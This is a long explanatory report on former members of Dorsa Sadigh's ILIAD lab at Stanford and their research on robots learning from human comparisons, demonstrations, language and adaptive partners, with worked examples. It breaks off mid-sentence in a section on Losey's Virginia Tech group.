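# Alumni of Dorsa Sadigh's ILIAD Lab at Stanford and Their Later Work

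## Who the alumni are and where they went

The Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) at Stanford University develops algorithms for robots and other AI agents that work with people. Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science, leads the lab. Sadigh earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Dorsa Sadigh*. Erdem Bıyık, the earliest doctoral student among the lab's alumni, started at Stanford in September 2017.

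Stanford ILIAD describes its theoretical aim as formalising interaction between people and machines and building learning and control methods on that basis, with tools from game theory, cognitive science, optimisation and representation learning (the study of how a program can reduce raw data to useful features). Its practical aim is robots that can "coordinate, collaborate, compete, or influence humans". Influence is the unusual item in that list. People react to robots, so a robot's actions change what a person does next. The lab needs game theory to account for this, whereas a robot that treats people as moving obstacles only has to predict where they will go.

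Three of the lab's ideas reappear in its alumni's later work: learning goals from comparisons, modelling a partner who adapts, and using language and large datasets to teach robots.

### The vocabulary, with a robot in the kitchen

A robot arm loading a dishwasher must constantly turn what it observes, through a camera and sensors in its joints, into movement. The mapping from what it observes to what it does is its *policy*. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states (where the arm and the glass are) and actions (how the motors turn) in one complete movement, such as from reaching for a wine glass to letting go of it in the rack.

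Some trajectories are better than others, so the arm needs a way to compare them. A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour, so that the arm can search for the behaviour with the highest score. The rule might add points for each glass in the rack and subtract points for a chip and for every second that passes. But few people could say how many seconds a chipped glass is worth, and a robot with badly balanced penalties will either break things or work too slowly.

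It is easier for the owner to judge the arm's behavior than to specify a reward function for it. The owner sees two trajectories, a quick one that swings the glass out over the tiled floor and a slow one that keeps it above the counter, and says which is better. The answer is a *preference comparison*. If the owner picks the slow one, every candidate reward function that puts speed far above safety becomes less probable, and after enough answers the remaining candidates imply mostly the same behavior. Each question uses up some of the owner's patience, so it is a waste to ask whether a glass in the rack is better than a broken one, because nearly every candidate predicts the same answer. *Active learning* means choosing the next question so that its answer is likely to teach the learner the most. In practice that tends to be a pair of trajectories that the candidates rank differently and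 the owner can still tell apart.

The owner could also skip the scoring and guide the arm through the job a few dozen times. *Imitation learning* trains a robot to reproduce what a person demonstrated. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, copies the demonstrated action in each state, such as closing the gripper when it and the glass are in certain positions. This works while the arm stays close to the demonstrated states. A small slip can take it to a state where it has nothing to copy, and the next slip then tends to be bigger.

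Now suppose the owner and the arm work at the sink together. The owner has some strategy, perhaps washing the glasses first while the pans soak, but the arm's camera shows only hands and dishes. The arm can compress the last few minutes into a small set of numbers that help predict the owner's next move. A compact learned code like this, for something not directly observed, is called a *latent variable*. Training finds whatever code predicts well, so nobody has to label it "glasses first". If the owner changes strategy tonight because of what the arm did yesterday, the arm also needs to learn how the code changes from one evening to the next.

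After a week or two, the pair may have settled on the arm doing the top rack and the owner doing the bottom one. The reverse would have worked equally well if both kept to it. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate that partners adopt through repeated interaction. It can fail when a guest with other habits takes over the sink.

An owner who cannot easily use their hands might instead steer the arm with a joystick. The joystick moves in two directions and the arm has six or seven joints, so the robot has to control the rest of the motion, for example by keeping a full glass upright while the owner steers it towards the table. In *shared autonomy*, the person's commands and the robot's assistance jointly control the arm.

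The newest term is the *vision-language-action model*, a large model that takes images and a written instruction ("put the blue mug on the top rack") and outputs robot actions. Georgia Tech's *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together* explains that engineers typically make one by fine-tuning an existing language model or vision-language model, which means training it further on new data. This helps because the existing model's training data already included mugs and racks, so the robot data mainly has to teach it how to move.

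### The thirteen on the lab's list

Stanford ILIAD's *People* page lists ten former doctoral students and three former postdocs, along with each person's next position. The last column below adds information from newer pages by the alumni or their universities.

| Name | Role and years | Co-adviser | Next post, as the lab lists it | Newer information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Losey | Postdoc, 2019–2020 | – | Assistant professor, Virginia Tech | Associate professor, Virginia Tech |
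| Erdem Bıyık | PhD, 2017–2022 | – | Assistant professor, University of Southern California (USC), in 2023 | Same post, after a postdoc at Berkeley |
| Zhangjie Cao | PhD, 2018–2022 | – | Quantitative research, JQinvestments, China | – |
| Mengxi Li | PhD, 2018–2023 | Jeannette Bohg | Citadel Securities | – |
| Minae Kwon | PhD, 2018–2023 | – | Anthropic | – |
| Andy Shih | PhD, 2019–2024 | Stefano Ermon | Anthropic | – |
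| Yuchen Cui | Postdoc, 2022–2024 | – | Assistant professor, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | – |
| Suneel Belkhale | PhD, 2020–2025 | – | Figure AI | – |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | PhD, 2019–2025 | Percy Liang | Research scientist, Toyota Research Institute | Assistant professor, Georgia Tech, after Walden Robotics |
| Shuang Li | Postdoc, 2024–2025 | Shuran Song | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind | – |
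| Joey Hejna | PhD, 2021–2026 | – | Cursor | – |
| Priya Sundaresan | PhD, 2021–2026 | Jeannette Bohg | Google DeepMind | – |
| Jennifer Grannen | PhD, 2021–2026 | – | Walden Robotics | – |

Karamcheti's entry on the lab's list is the most out of date, ending at the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research arm. Georgia Tech's page *Siddharth Karamcheti* adds a later job as Autonomy Research Lead at Walden Robotics. Walden makes factory robots and spun out of the institute in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*. By the end of August 2026, Karamcheti was joining Georgia Tech as an assistant professor, the third employer in little more than a year after the doctorate.

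Losey is still at Virginia Tech, and the university's *Dylan Losey named John R. Jones III Faculty Fellow* (2026) lists him as an associate professor, a promotion from his earlier rank. Between finishing his doctorate in June 2022 and starting at USC in August 2023, Bıyık was a postdoc with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to keep AI systems beneficial to people.

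Losey and Bıyık now have alumni of their own. Virginia Tech's *People* lists six former doctoral students and postdocs from Losey's group, including Heramb Nemlekar, who became an assistant professor. The USC Lira Lab's *People* lists four from Bıyık's group, all of whom had a second adviser. One of them, Anthony Liang, went to the Toyota Research Institute.

The evidence for the other ten is thinner. The lab's list gives each person's next job, which may no longer be current for someone who left in 2022 or 2023, and it gives no team or project for anyone who went to a company. Personal pages add little, because people tend to abandon them when they leave the university. *Minae Kwon* still lists Kwon as a doctoral student, and its latest news dates from August 2023. *Joey Hejna* lists Hejna as a third-year doctoral student. Shih's page gives the degree and both advisers but no employer. These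 gaps are no reason to doubt the list, but the public record for Kwon and Shih, for example, supports little more than "went to Anthropic".

The first listed destination was an AI or robotics company for eight of the thirteen (counting the Toyota Research Institute as one), a university for three and finance for two. Karamcheti has since returned to academia, which makes the split seven, four and two if no one else has moved. Thirteen people are too few to show much of a pattern, but two of the three postdocs, Losey and Cui, went straight to professorships, while none of the ten doctoral students did. All six doctoral students who finished in 2024 or later went first to a company that builds AI or robots.

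### Cao, the two Lis, Sundaresan and Grannen

The two alumni who went into finance had both worked on how robots learn from people. Cao led *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021), with Mengxi Li and Sadigh among the co-authors. In imitation learning, the demonstrator's body may move differently from the robot's, so the robot can't copy everything it sees. The paper deals with how the robot can work out which demonstrations are worth following.

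Mengxi Li came to Stanford from Tsinghua University in 2018 and split the doctorate between Sadigh's lab and Bohg's, which works on robot perception and manipulation. A 2020 paper by Li is about how a robot can fit its control mapping, meaning which push on the joystick produces which motion of the arm, to the user's preference. Another, from 2021, is about people who shove a moving robot to correct it, where the robot has to interpret a whole series of shoves as evidence of what the person wants. Li also wrote with Kwon about leading and following in teams of people and robots, and with Losey about roles in teams of robots. Li's next employer, according to the lab's list, was Citadel Securities, a trading firm.

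Before Stanford, Sundaresan and Grannen had written several papers together with the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg on getting robots to untangle knotted cables. In Sadigh's lab, both turned to robots that feed people who cannot eat unaided. Such a robot has to pick up food that slides, squashes or wraps around a fork, and then bring the bite safely to the mouth. Sundaresan, in *Priya Sundaresan*, lists work on skewering food using both vision and touch, picking up a series of bites across a whole plate, and transferring food into the mouth, the last with Grannen and Belkhale. Sundaresan later worked on *RT-Sketch* (2024), in which a person gives a robot its goal as a hand-drawn sketch, and *HoMeR* (2026), on imitation learning for robots that drive around as well as grasp. Sundaresan interned at Google DeepMind before taking a job there.

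Grannen's own research was on robots with two arms. Stanford University lists a 2022 paper on scooping food with both arms and *Stabilize to Act* (2023), where one arm holds an object still to make the other's task easier. The work then moved towards conversation. In *Vocal Sandbox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) built a system that a person can teach while working with it, and tried it on a stop-motion film. Over two hours of continuous collaboration, the person taught the robot increasingly complex motion skills, and together they made a 52-second film of 232 frames. The user had plenty of practice with the system, so the film shows what such teaching can achieve but not how quickly a newcomer could achieve it. *ProVox* (2025), a project of Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, addressed the problem of robots that wait for every order. Its robot infers the partner's goals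 from the first few exchanges and plans helpful actions before the partner asks. Grannen then went to Walden Robotics, where Karamcheti also worked.

Shuang Li was a postdoc shared with the Stanford roboticist Shuran Song from 2024 to 2025, the shortest stay in the lab of the five. Li is the only one of the three postdocs whom the lab lists as going to a company.

### Annie Xie and the students outside the list

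Annie Xie does not appear among ILIAD's alumni but is first author of *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), a paper central to the lab's work on partners who adapt. Dylan Losey is second author, and Chelsea Finn and Sadigh are the last two. Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey* page lists the paper first among Losey's selected publications. The *Lab Members* page of IRIS, Finn's lab at Stanford, lists Xie among its former doctoral students and gives Google DeepMind as Xie's employer. Finn was probably Xie's adviser, though the page does not name advisers.

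Some students who worked in ILIAD before starting a doctorate also stayed in research. Vivek Myers, an undergraduate in the lab until 2022 and a co-author of Kwon's, went on to a doctorate at Berkeley. Bidipta Sarkar began one at Oxford, and Yilun Hao, a master's student who worked on Cao's imitation paper, began one at MIT.

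## Bıyık and Hejna on learning from people's comparisons

In Sadigh's lab, Erdem Bıyık studied how to choose the two trajectories that a robot asks a person to compare. Joey Hejna later studied whether the robot needs a reward function to learn from such comparisons.

### Choosing the question

A robot that learns from answers needs a model of how people choose. The lab's usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person tends to pick the trajectory with the higher total reward R but sometimes gets it wrong:

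P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

In the model, a person is equally likely to choose either option when their rewards are equal. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.88. The model therefore predicts many mistakes when the rewards are close and few when they are far apart.

The robot doesn't know R, so it keeps a set of candidate reward functions with a probability for each. For Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, a candidate is a set of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles. (Dylan Losey is one of the co-authors.) After each answer the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability with which that candidate predicted the answer, then rescales the results to sum to one:

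P(candidate | answer) ∝ P(answer | candidate) × P(candidate)

Suppose two equally likely candidates remain for the dishwasher arm, "careful" and "hurried". The owner compares a slow trajectory above the counter (A) with a quick one over the tiles (B). The owner would pick A with probability 0.9 under "careful" and 0.2 under "hurried". If the owner picks A, the probability of "careful" rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

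The popular way to choose questions at the time was volume removal, which Sadigh had used in a 2017 paper. It picks the question expected to remove the most total probability in the multiplication step, before rescaling. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories is one of the best possible questions by this measure. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half of the total probability. But every candidate's probability is halved, so after rescaling the robot has learned nothing. In the dishwasher example, the useful question removes 0.495 on average and the useless one removes 0.5, so volume removal ranks the useless one higher. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on another question first.

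Near-identical options are also a problem. If a robot is learning how fast to move, asking a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference.

The replacement was information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the reward function:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | candidate)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(answer) is high when the robot can't predict what the person will say. The subtracted average is high when even someone with a known reward function would find it hard to choose. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

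In the example, the average probability of A across the two candidates is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. The entropy is 0.469 bits under "careful" and 0.722 under "hurried", an average of 0.595. The difference, about 0.40 bits, is how much information the answer is expected to provide about which candidate is right. If A had a probability of 0.5 under both candidates, the difference would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the answer would provide no information.

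Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Bıyık and colleagues also added a rule for when to stop asking questions. It assigns each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, and ends the questioning once no remaining question is worth its penalty.

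Bıyık later said the approach was ten times as data-efficient as the methods of the time. That matters most when answers are hard to collect. One later project used the approach to learn which gaits people preferred in a lower-body exoskeleton, where someone had to walk in the device to try each gait. The approach's weak point is its model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the robot's estimates of which questions are easy to answer will be wrong too.

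### Bıyık's group at USC

To estimate information gain, a robot has to draw many candidate reward functions and compare their predictions. This takes little computation when each candidate is a handful of weights, but much more when the reward function is a neural network with thousands of parameters. The common workaround is to train several networks separately and see where they disagree. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses less computation by letting the network vary in only 200 directions and tracking the uncertainty in those with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate as measurements arrive. Each answer then needs one quick update instead of retraining on all earlier answers.

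Across 12 simulated control tasks, each with 60 questions answered by a simulated person, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives and trained about five times faster than a set of separate networks. The final policies were about equally good whichever method chose the questions, so the method's advantage is that it needs less computing time and fewer answers.

Another way to get more information from each answer is to let people respond in words. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) show the user one trajectory instead of two, and the user types a remark such as "move farther from the stove". The system first learns from pairs of trajectories, each with a written description of how the two differ. It represents trajectories and sentences as vectors in a shared space, so that adding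 the sentence's vector to the trajectory's gives the position of an imaginary, improved trajectory.

Each remark then yields two kinds of comparison. First, the user prefers the improved trajectory to the one they were shown. Second, the user mentioned the stove when they could have mentioned speed, so the stove probably matters more to them. The system therefore counts the improved trajectory as better than those that other remarks would have produced. In simulation, the system learned the reward function better from both kinds of comparison than from either alone.

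Ten people tested this on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 answers with each method. On average, they rated the language version 23.9% higher, and it took 11.3% less time per question, including typing. Nine found language time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient and only six found language convenient, which makes sense because language requires people to think of something to say. Ratings of the robot's behaviour dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks. Yang and colleagues had no firm explanation for the dip, and with ten participants it could be noise.

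The 2024 system showed trajectories at random, and its developers named active learning as the next step. LiraLab's publications list includes an extended version in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* (2026), whose title now begins with "Active Reward Learning".

Language can also fix a subtler problem called causal confusion, in which a reward model learns to favor something that merely accompanies what the person cares about. Suppose a person always prefers the trajectory in which the robot picks up a big red box over the one with a small blue box. The person may care about size, but a reward model can fit every answer perfectly by favoring red. More comparisons of the same sort won't help, since they fit both explanations.

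Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to the answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. The method splits each trajectory's representation into the part along that direction and the remainder. It trains the reward model to explain the preference using the part along that direction, and the stricter of two versions also trains it to score the remainder the same for both trajectories. This leaves colour, which nobody gave as a reason, with little influence.

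The main test used simulated tasks with two cubes. The larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the colours were swapped afterwards. For picking up the larger cube, a reward model trained on two tasks without reasons ranked 60% of the swapped pairs correctly, while the stricter version with reasons ranked 82% correctly. When the models saw camera images, the figures were 17% and 71%. A score of 17% is far below chance, so that model had learned to rank by colour. Without images, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the answers came with reasons. With four tasks, however, the stricter version did slightly worse on pulling than the model trained without reasons, at 86% against 91%.

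A program generated all the preferences and reasons, though, and in the cube tests the reason always named exactly the right feature. People may give vague reasons, or reasons that aren't their real ones. Hwang and colleagues list noisy reasons and the lack of real-robot tests among the study's limitations.

### Robometer: comparisons without a person

Robometer, Bıyık's largest project on comparisons, does not need a person to answer them. It is a general reward model for robots that takes a video and a written instruction and outputs how far the task has progressed at each frame. Earlier models of this kind learned mostly from successful demonstrations, which are easy to label because progress can rise from 0 to 1 over the video. Failed attempts are harder to label. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and grabs it again, it has made some progress, but it is hard to say how much.

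A failed attempt is clearly worse than a success at the same task, so the two can be compared without giving either a number. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on more than a million trajectories, including human videos, from 21 kinds of robot and body. They built the comparisons automatically. Some pair a success with a failure, and others pair a video that matches the instruction with one that shows a different task. The rest pair a successful video with a copy that runs partly backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work.

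To see whether comparisons helped, they trained versions of Robometer with and without them and tested how well each ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. The best competing model, RoboReward, reached 0.50, and Robometer trained on RoboReward's data reached 0.55. Much of Robometer's lead over RoboReward therefore comes from its larger and more varied dataset.

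Liang and colleagues then used Robometer's output as the reward while a real arm practised. Success on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. Each percentage is based on 20 trials.

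Robometer is the most practical result to come out of the lab's work on comparisons, but it solves a different problem from the one in *Asking Easy Questions*. It can detect whether the glass reached the rack, but it cannot learn that this owner would rather wait than see the glass swing out over the tiles.

### Hejna: skipping the reward function

Hejna stayed with human preferences and worked on the second half of the usual procedure. Once a robot has a reward function, it still needs reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error, to find a policy that scores well. This step is slow and often unstable. Hejna's early papers with Sadigh reduced the work involved. One trained preference models on other tasks beforehand so that a new task needed fewer answers from people, and *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) dropped the separate reward function but still learned the long-term value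 of each action.

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) learned a policy directly from people's comparisons. They did this work in the lab, with Sadigh as last author. The paper starts from a flaw in the choice model above. Suppose a robot earns reward only on reaching a mug, and a person compares two short clips in which it doesn't get there. In one the arm moves towards the mug, and in the other it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either, but almost anyone would choose the clip where the arm gets closer.

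The alternative is to assume that people judge by regret, or how far each action falls short of the best one available. The *advantage* A(s, a) expresses this as a number. It is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. The choice model keeps its form, with the sum of advantages over a clip in place of the sum of rewards:

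P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp ΣA(clip 1) / (exp ΣA(clip 1) + exp ΣA(clip 2))

(The full version gives later steps in a clip less weight.)

The shortcut comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant in which the agent also gets credit for keeping its actions varied. There, the optimal policy π has a known relation to the advantage, where α sets how much variety counts:

π(a | s) = exp(A(s, a) / α), and so A(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

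Substituting this into the choice model removes the advantage. A clip's score becomes α times the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the clip's actions. Training adjusts the policy so that preferred clips score higher than rejected ones. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to classify images, and it requires no reward model or trial and error.

Learning the advantage first and deriving the policy from it would be difficult, because exp(A/α) must add up to one over all possible actions, and this is very hard to enforce on a large network. A policy meets the condition automatically, since its outputs are already probabilities. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the optimal policy when given unlimited answers from someone who chooses by regret. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour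 actions nobody has compared. The researchers therefore give the rejected clip's score less than full weight, which favours policies that stay close to the data.

They tested Contrastive Preference Learning on six simulated manipulation tasks, using attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward function from the same data and then applied reinforcement learning. When the robot observed positions directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, Contrastive Preference Learning outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it and the main baseline performed about equally when each clip appeared in one comparison, but it did better on four tasks and tied on a fifth when each clip appeared in many. It trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for the baseline.

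The simulated person in these tests chose by regret, so the tests can't show whether real people do. A smaller experiment used 100 or 500 real human answers per dataset, on simulated walking and hopping. The new method was clearly best on one of four datasets, came within a point of the best on another, and did worse on the other two, one of them badly (48 points against 77 for the best rival). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the bad result came from that dataset's answers, which a single person gave by following rules set in advance. They may be right, but real labellers often work from written rules too.

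### Language models, and Cursor

Contrastive Preference Learning also applies to chatbots, with the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action. If each clip is one step long and both start from the same state, the method reduces to Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafailov had introduced earlier in 2023 and is a popular way to train language models on preferences. The general method could in principle learn from entire conversations, but Hejna and colleagues knew of no preference data of that kind at the time.

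Hejna moved to language models with *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a paper led by Omar Shaikh at Stanford. Its method is for people who want a model to write the way they do but have only a few samples of their writing. The method assumes that each sample is better than anything the model currently produces for the same task. Each sample can therefore be compared with many of the model's drafts, and these comparisons are used to train the model by preference optimisation. As with Robometer, no person has to make the comparisons.

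Hejna also worked on selecting data for robots before joining Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. No public source links these methods to Cursor's products.

### How much a comparison can teach

Bıyık and Sadigh co-authored *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a long critique, led by Stephen Casper and Xander Davies, of this kind of training. Bıyık's own group cites it for problems with plain comparisons. Yang and colleagues cite it to say that people's answers are unreliable, especially when the options are about equally good, and Hwang and colleagues cite it to say that an answer is ambiguous when the trajectories differ in several ways at once.

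A comparison between two options also gives the robot at most one bit of information. Picking out one of a thousand equally likely reward functions takes about ten bits, so the robot needs at least ten answers if each gives a full bit, or about 25 if each gives 0.40 bits, as in the dishwasher question. A demonstration can give far more information because it shows what to do at every moment.

In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025), an article for *AI Magazine*, Bıyık concedes that comparisons spare people the work of demonstrating but may need so many rounds that they become impractical for ordinary users. Bıyık proposes using information gain to choose better questions, and accepting richer answers. The lab had already let people say that two options were "about the same", or how strongly they preferred one, and language also lets them choose the topic of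 their feedback. By Bıyık's figures, learning from language is almost twice as fast overall as learning from comparisons. Since the user study found that language saved only 11.3% of the time per question, most of that speed-up would have to come from asking fewer questions. Losey's work on mixed feedback similarly combines several kinds of human input.

This is a good answer to the shortage of information, but it does less about inconsistency. More answers will average out the random slips that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, but not a bias or a disagreement between people. Bıyık and Kwon tried choice models from behavioural economics that account for how people misjudge risk, and another of the lab's projects learned several reward functions at once from a mixed group's rankings. But when Zhou and Bıyık tried crowd-sourced answers in 2026, neither their method nor any of the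 four alternatives predicted the answers well. They attribute this to the mix of preferences in the crowd and say that their method is mainly for learning from one person.

In his article, Bıyık is more hopeful about interventions, when a person grabs the robot's arm or takes over the controls. MILE, a method from the USC group, models the decision to intervene. It assumes that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if the difference outweighs the effort. So the robot learns from the timing of an intervention, and also from its absence, which it treats as mild approval. This gives the robot feedback at every moment without asking questions, but only if the person is watching, because someone who has left the room doesn't intervene either.

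## Losey, Xie and Shih on partners that adapt to each other

A person who works beside a robot will start to act differently because of what the robot did earlier, while someone who only answers its questions can keep the same preferences. At Stanford, Dylan Losey, Annie Xie and Andy Shih all studied partners that adapt in this way. Losey began with the simplest case, in which the robot becomes easier for a person to steer.

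### A joystick for seven joints

Someone who steers a wheelchair-mounted arm with a joystick usually has to switch between modes. The joystick moves the gripper in one mode and rotates it in another, so pouring a glass of water takes constant switching.

Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, replaced the modes with a learned code. Someone first guides the arm by hand through related tasks, which produces a set of states s and actions a. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each action into a code z of one or two numbers. Another, the decoder, tries to rebuild the action from the code and the current state:

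z = encoder(s, a)

â = decoder(z, s)

Training minimizes the error ‖a − â‖². An extra term keeps the distribution of codes close to a bell curve centered on zero, so that a small joystick movement doesn't cause a large robot movement. After training, the robot no longer needs the encoder. The joystick's position replaces z, and the decoder turns it into coordinated motion of all the joints. In a pouring task, moving the joystick in one direction might carry the cup level across the table, while moving it in the other tilts the cup.

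The decoder needs the state because the same push should have different effects at different moments. Pressing down should pour if the gripper holds a glass, but not if the gripper is empty. In a simulation where an arm traced a wave, the decoder's error was 1.4% of a standard linear method's error with the state and 98% without it.

Eleven people then used a real robot arm, trained on less than seven minutes of guided motion, to make a simplified apple pie. They finished faster and with less joystick input than when they used two joysticks and a mode button, but they did not clearly prefer the new method. Some missed the freedom of direct control. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and could not steer it back, because no demonstration had come near that position.

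In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), Losey, Jeon and colleagues added automatic help towards the user's goal and fitted the mapping between joystick and latent actions to each user. They tried the system with two disabled adults who use assistive devices every day. Karamcheti later added language to this kind of control.

### Predicting a partner's next strategy

A robot can also keep a compact representation of its partner's strategy. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that brakes for no apparent reason. The driver behind it slows down the first time and overtakes it the next. Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that a partner keeps one strategy during an interaction and may change it before the next.

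An encoder takes in everything the robot experienced in interaction i, written τᵢ, and predicts the partner's next strategy:

zᵢ₊₁ = encoder(τᵢ)

The robot never observes the true strategy, so training adjusts the encoder until a decoder can use z to predict the states and rewards that follow from the robot's actions in the next interaction. The robot's policy then picks each action based on the current state and z.

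So far the robot only reacts. It learns to influence its partner because training maximises reward over many interactions, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later ones count for less:

maximise Σᵢ γⁱ × (expected reward in interaction i)

The robot's behavior in one interaction helps determine the partner's strategy in the next, so the robot can do better overall by doing slightly worse now. In one simulation, the robot chased a hidden target that moved one step clockwise around a circle if the robot finished inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version that optimized only the current interaction reached the target accurately wherever it went. The full version deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target swinging back and forth near the robot's starting point.

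The main physical test was air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from the spot of the blocker's last block. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a code for the opponent, learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots. LILI stopped 91%. The blocker also earned a bonus for blocks on the left. With LILI, the striker aimed left 41% of the time, but it spread its shots evenly against a version without influence. Since the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, 41% is not far from the most any blocker could achieve.

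The evidence from play against a person is much weaker. The paper showed that LILI could influence a scripted robot, but its human test covered only prediction, with one expert who followed the same rule as the robot striker. The expert took 40 shots at each of two blockers. Ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 18, and the version of LILI without influence stopped 29. Xie and colleagues had meant to test the full method too, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when a human shot was slightly off. The pandemic also ruled out a planned study with more than ten players.

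### Losey's group at Virginia Tech

Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (2025) organises five years of the Virginia Tech group's research into three themes: control, representation and communication. The work on representation continues the two Stanford methods, using some codes to let a person steer a robot and others to let a robot plan around a person.

The control theme deals with the problem of the upside-down arm. It treats a learning robot as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes over time according to a rule, and asks whether its errors shrink or grow. Let e be the gap between the robot's state and a nearby demonstrated one. The function f describes how the state x changes under an action u, and π is the policy. For small gaps:

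rate of change of e ≈ (∇ₓf + ∇ᵤf · ∇ₓπ) e

The first term in the brackets is what would happen to the gap if the action stayed the same. The second is the effect of the policy's response to the gap.

Suppose a gripper slides along a rail, its action is its velocity, and the demonstrated action at some point is to stay still. The bracket then equals the slope of the policy. If the gripper slips 1 cm to the right of that point and the policy moves it left at 0.5 cm per second, the slope is −0.5 and the gripper's distance from the point halves every 1.4 seconds. If the policy moves it right at that speed, the distance doubles every 1.4 seconds. Behaviour cloning cannot distinguish these policies, because both match the demonstration at the demonstrated point.

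With several joints, the bracket becomes a matrix, and small gaps close if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the usual copying error whenever an eigenvalue has a positive real part. If the robot can't model its surroundings, the method also penalises policies that respond too strongly to them, since an unfamiliar puck can throw the arm off course. This second penalty can't be too large, or the arm would learn to ignore the puck.

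Ten people each controlled a real robot arm for about two and a half minutes of simplified air hockey. Policies trained with Stable-BC on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's play made more hits in a row than those trained with ordinary behaviour cloning. When Mehta and colleagues pooled all ten people's data, about 20 minutes, the two methods performed about equally, so Stable-BC is mainly useful when data is scarce. The theory also covers only small gaps, and its penalty encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it, so an arm that has ended up upside down could still be stuck.

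The group's work on control also covers what people give the robot to learn from. A person might guide an arm through a whole task, push it to correct part of a movement, or rank several attempts. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, turn all of these into comparisons:

- A demonstration should score higher than slightly deformed copies of itself.
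- A correction should score higher than the piece of movement it replaced, and higher than deformed copies of itself.
- A ranking already says which attempt should score higher.

A neural network learns one reward function from all the comparisons, using the same choice model as Bıyık. An optimiser then finds a high-scoring trajectory, so the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error next to a person.

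In the user study, 15 people taught a real robot arm from scratch. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to stay away from the participant, and five to scoop and pour. Everyone used four learning methods in varied order and gave each one six pieces of teaching. For the combined method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The combined method made smaller errors than all three other methods on the distance task. On the other two tasks, it beat the two more elaborate methods but did not beat behaviour cloning by a statistically reliable margin. Participants rated it the best learner. They also preferred it to the two elaborate methods, perhaps partly because it took about 10 minutes and those took more than 15.

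The communication theme is about making people better teachers by showing them what the robot has learned. One of the group's devices wraps inflatable bags around the arm. Several copies of the policy each propose an action, and the bags inflate where the copies disagree, so a person guiding the arm can feel where it needs more teaching. To choose signals, the group maximises

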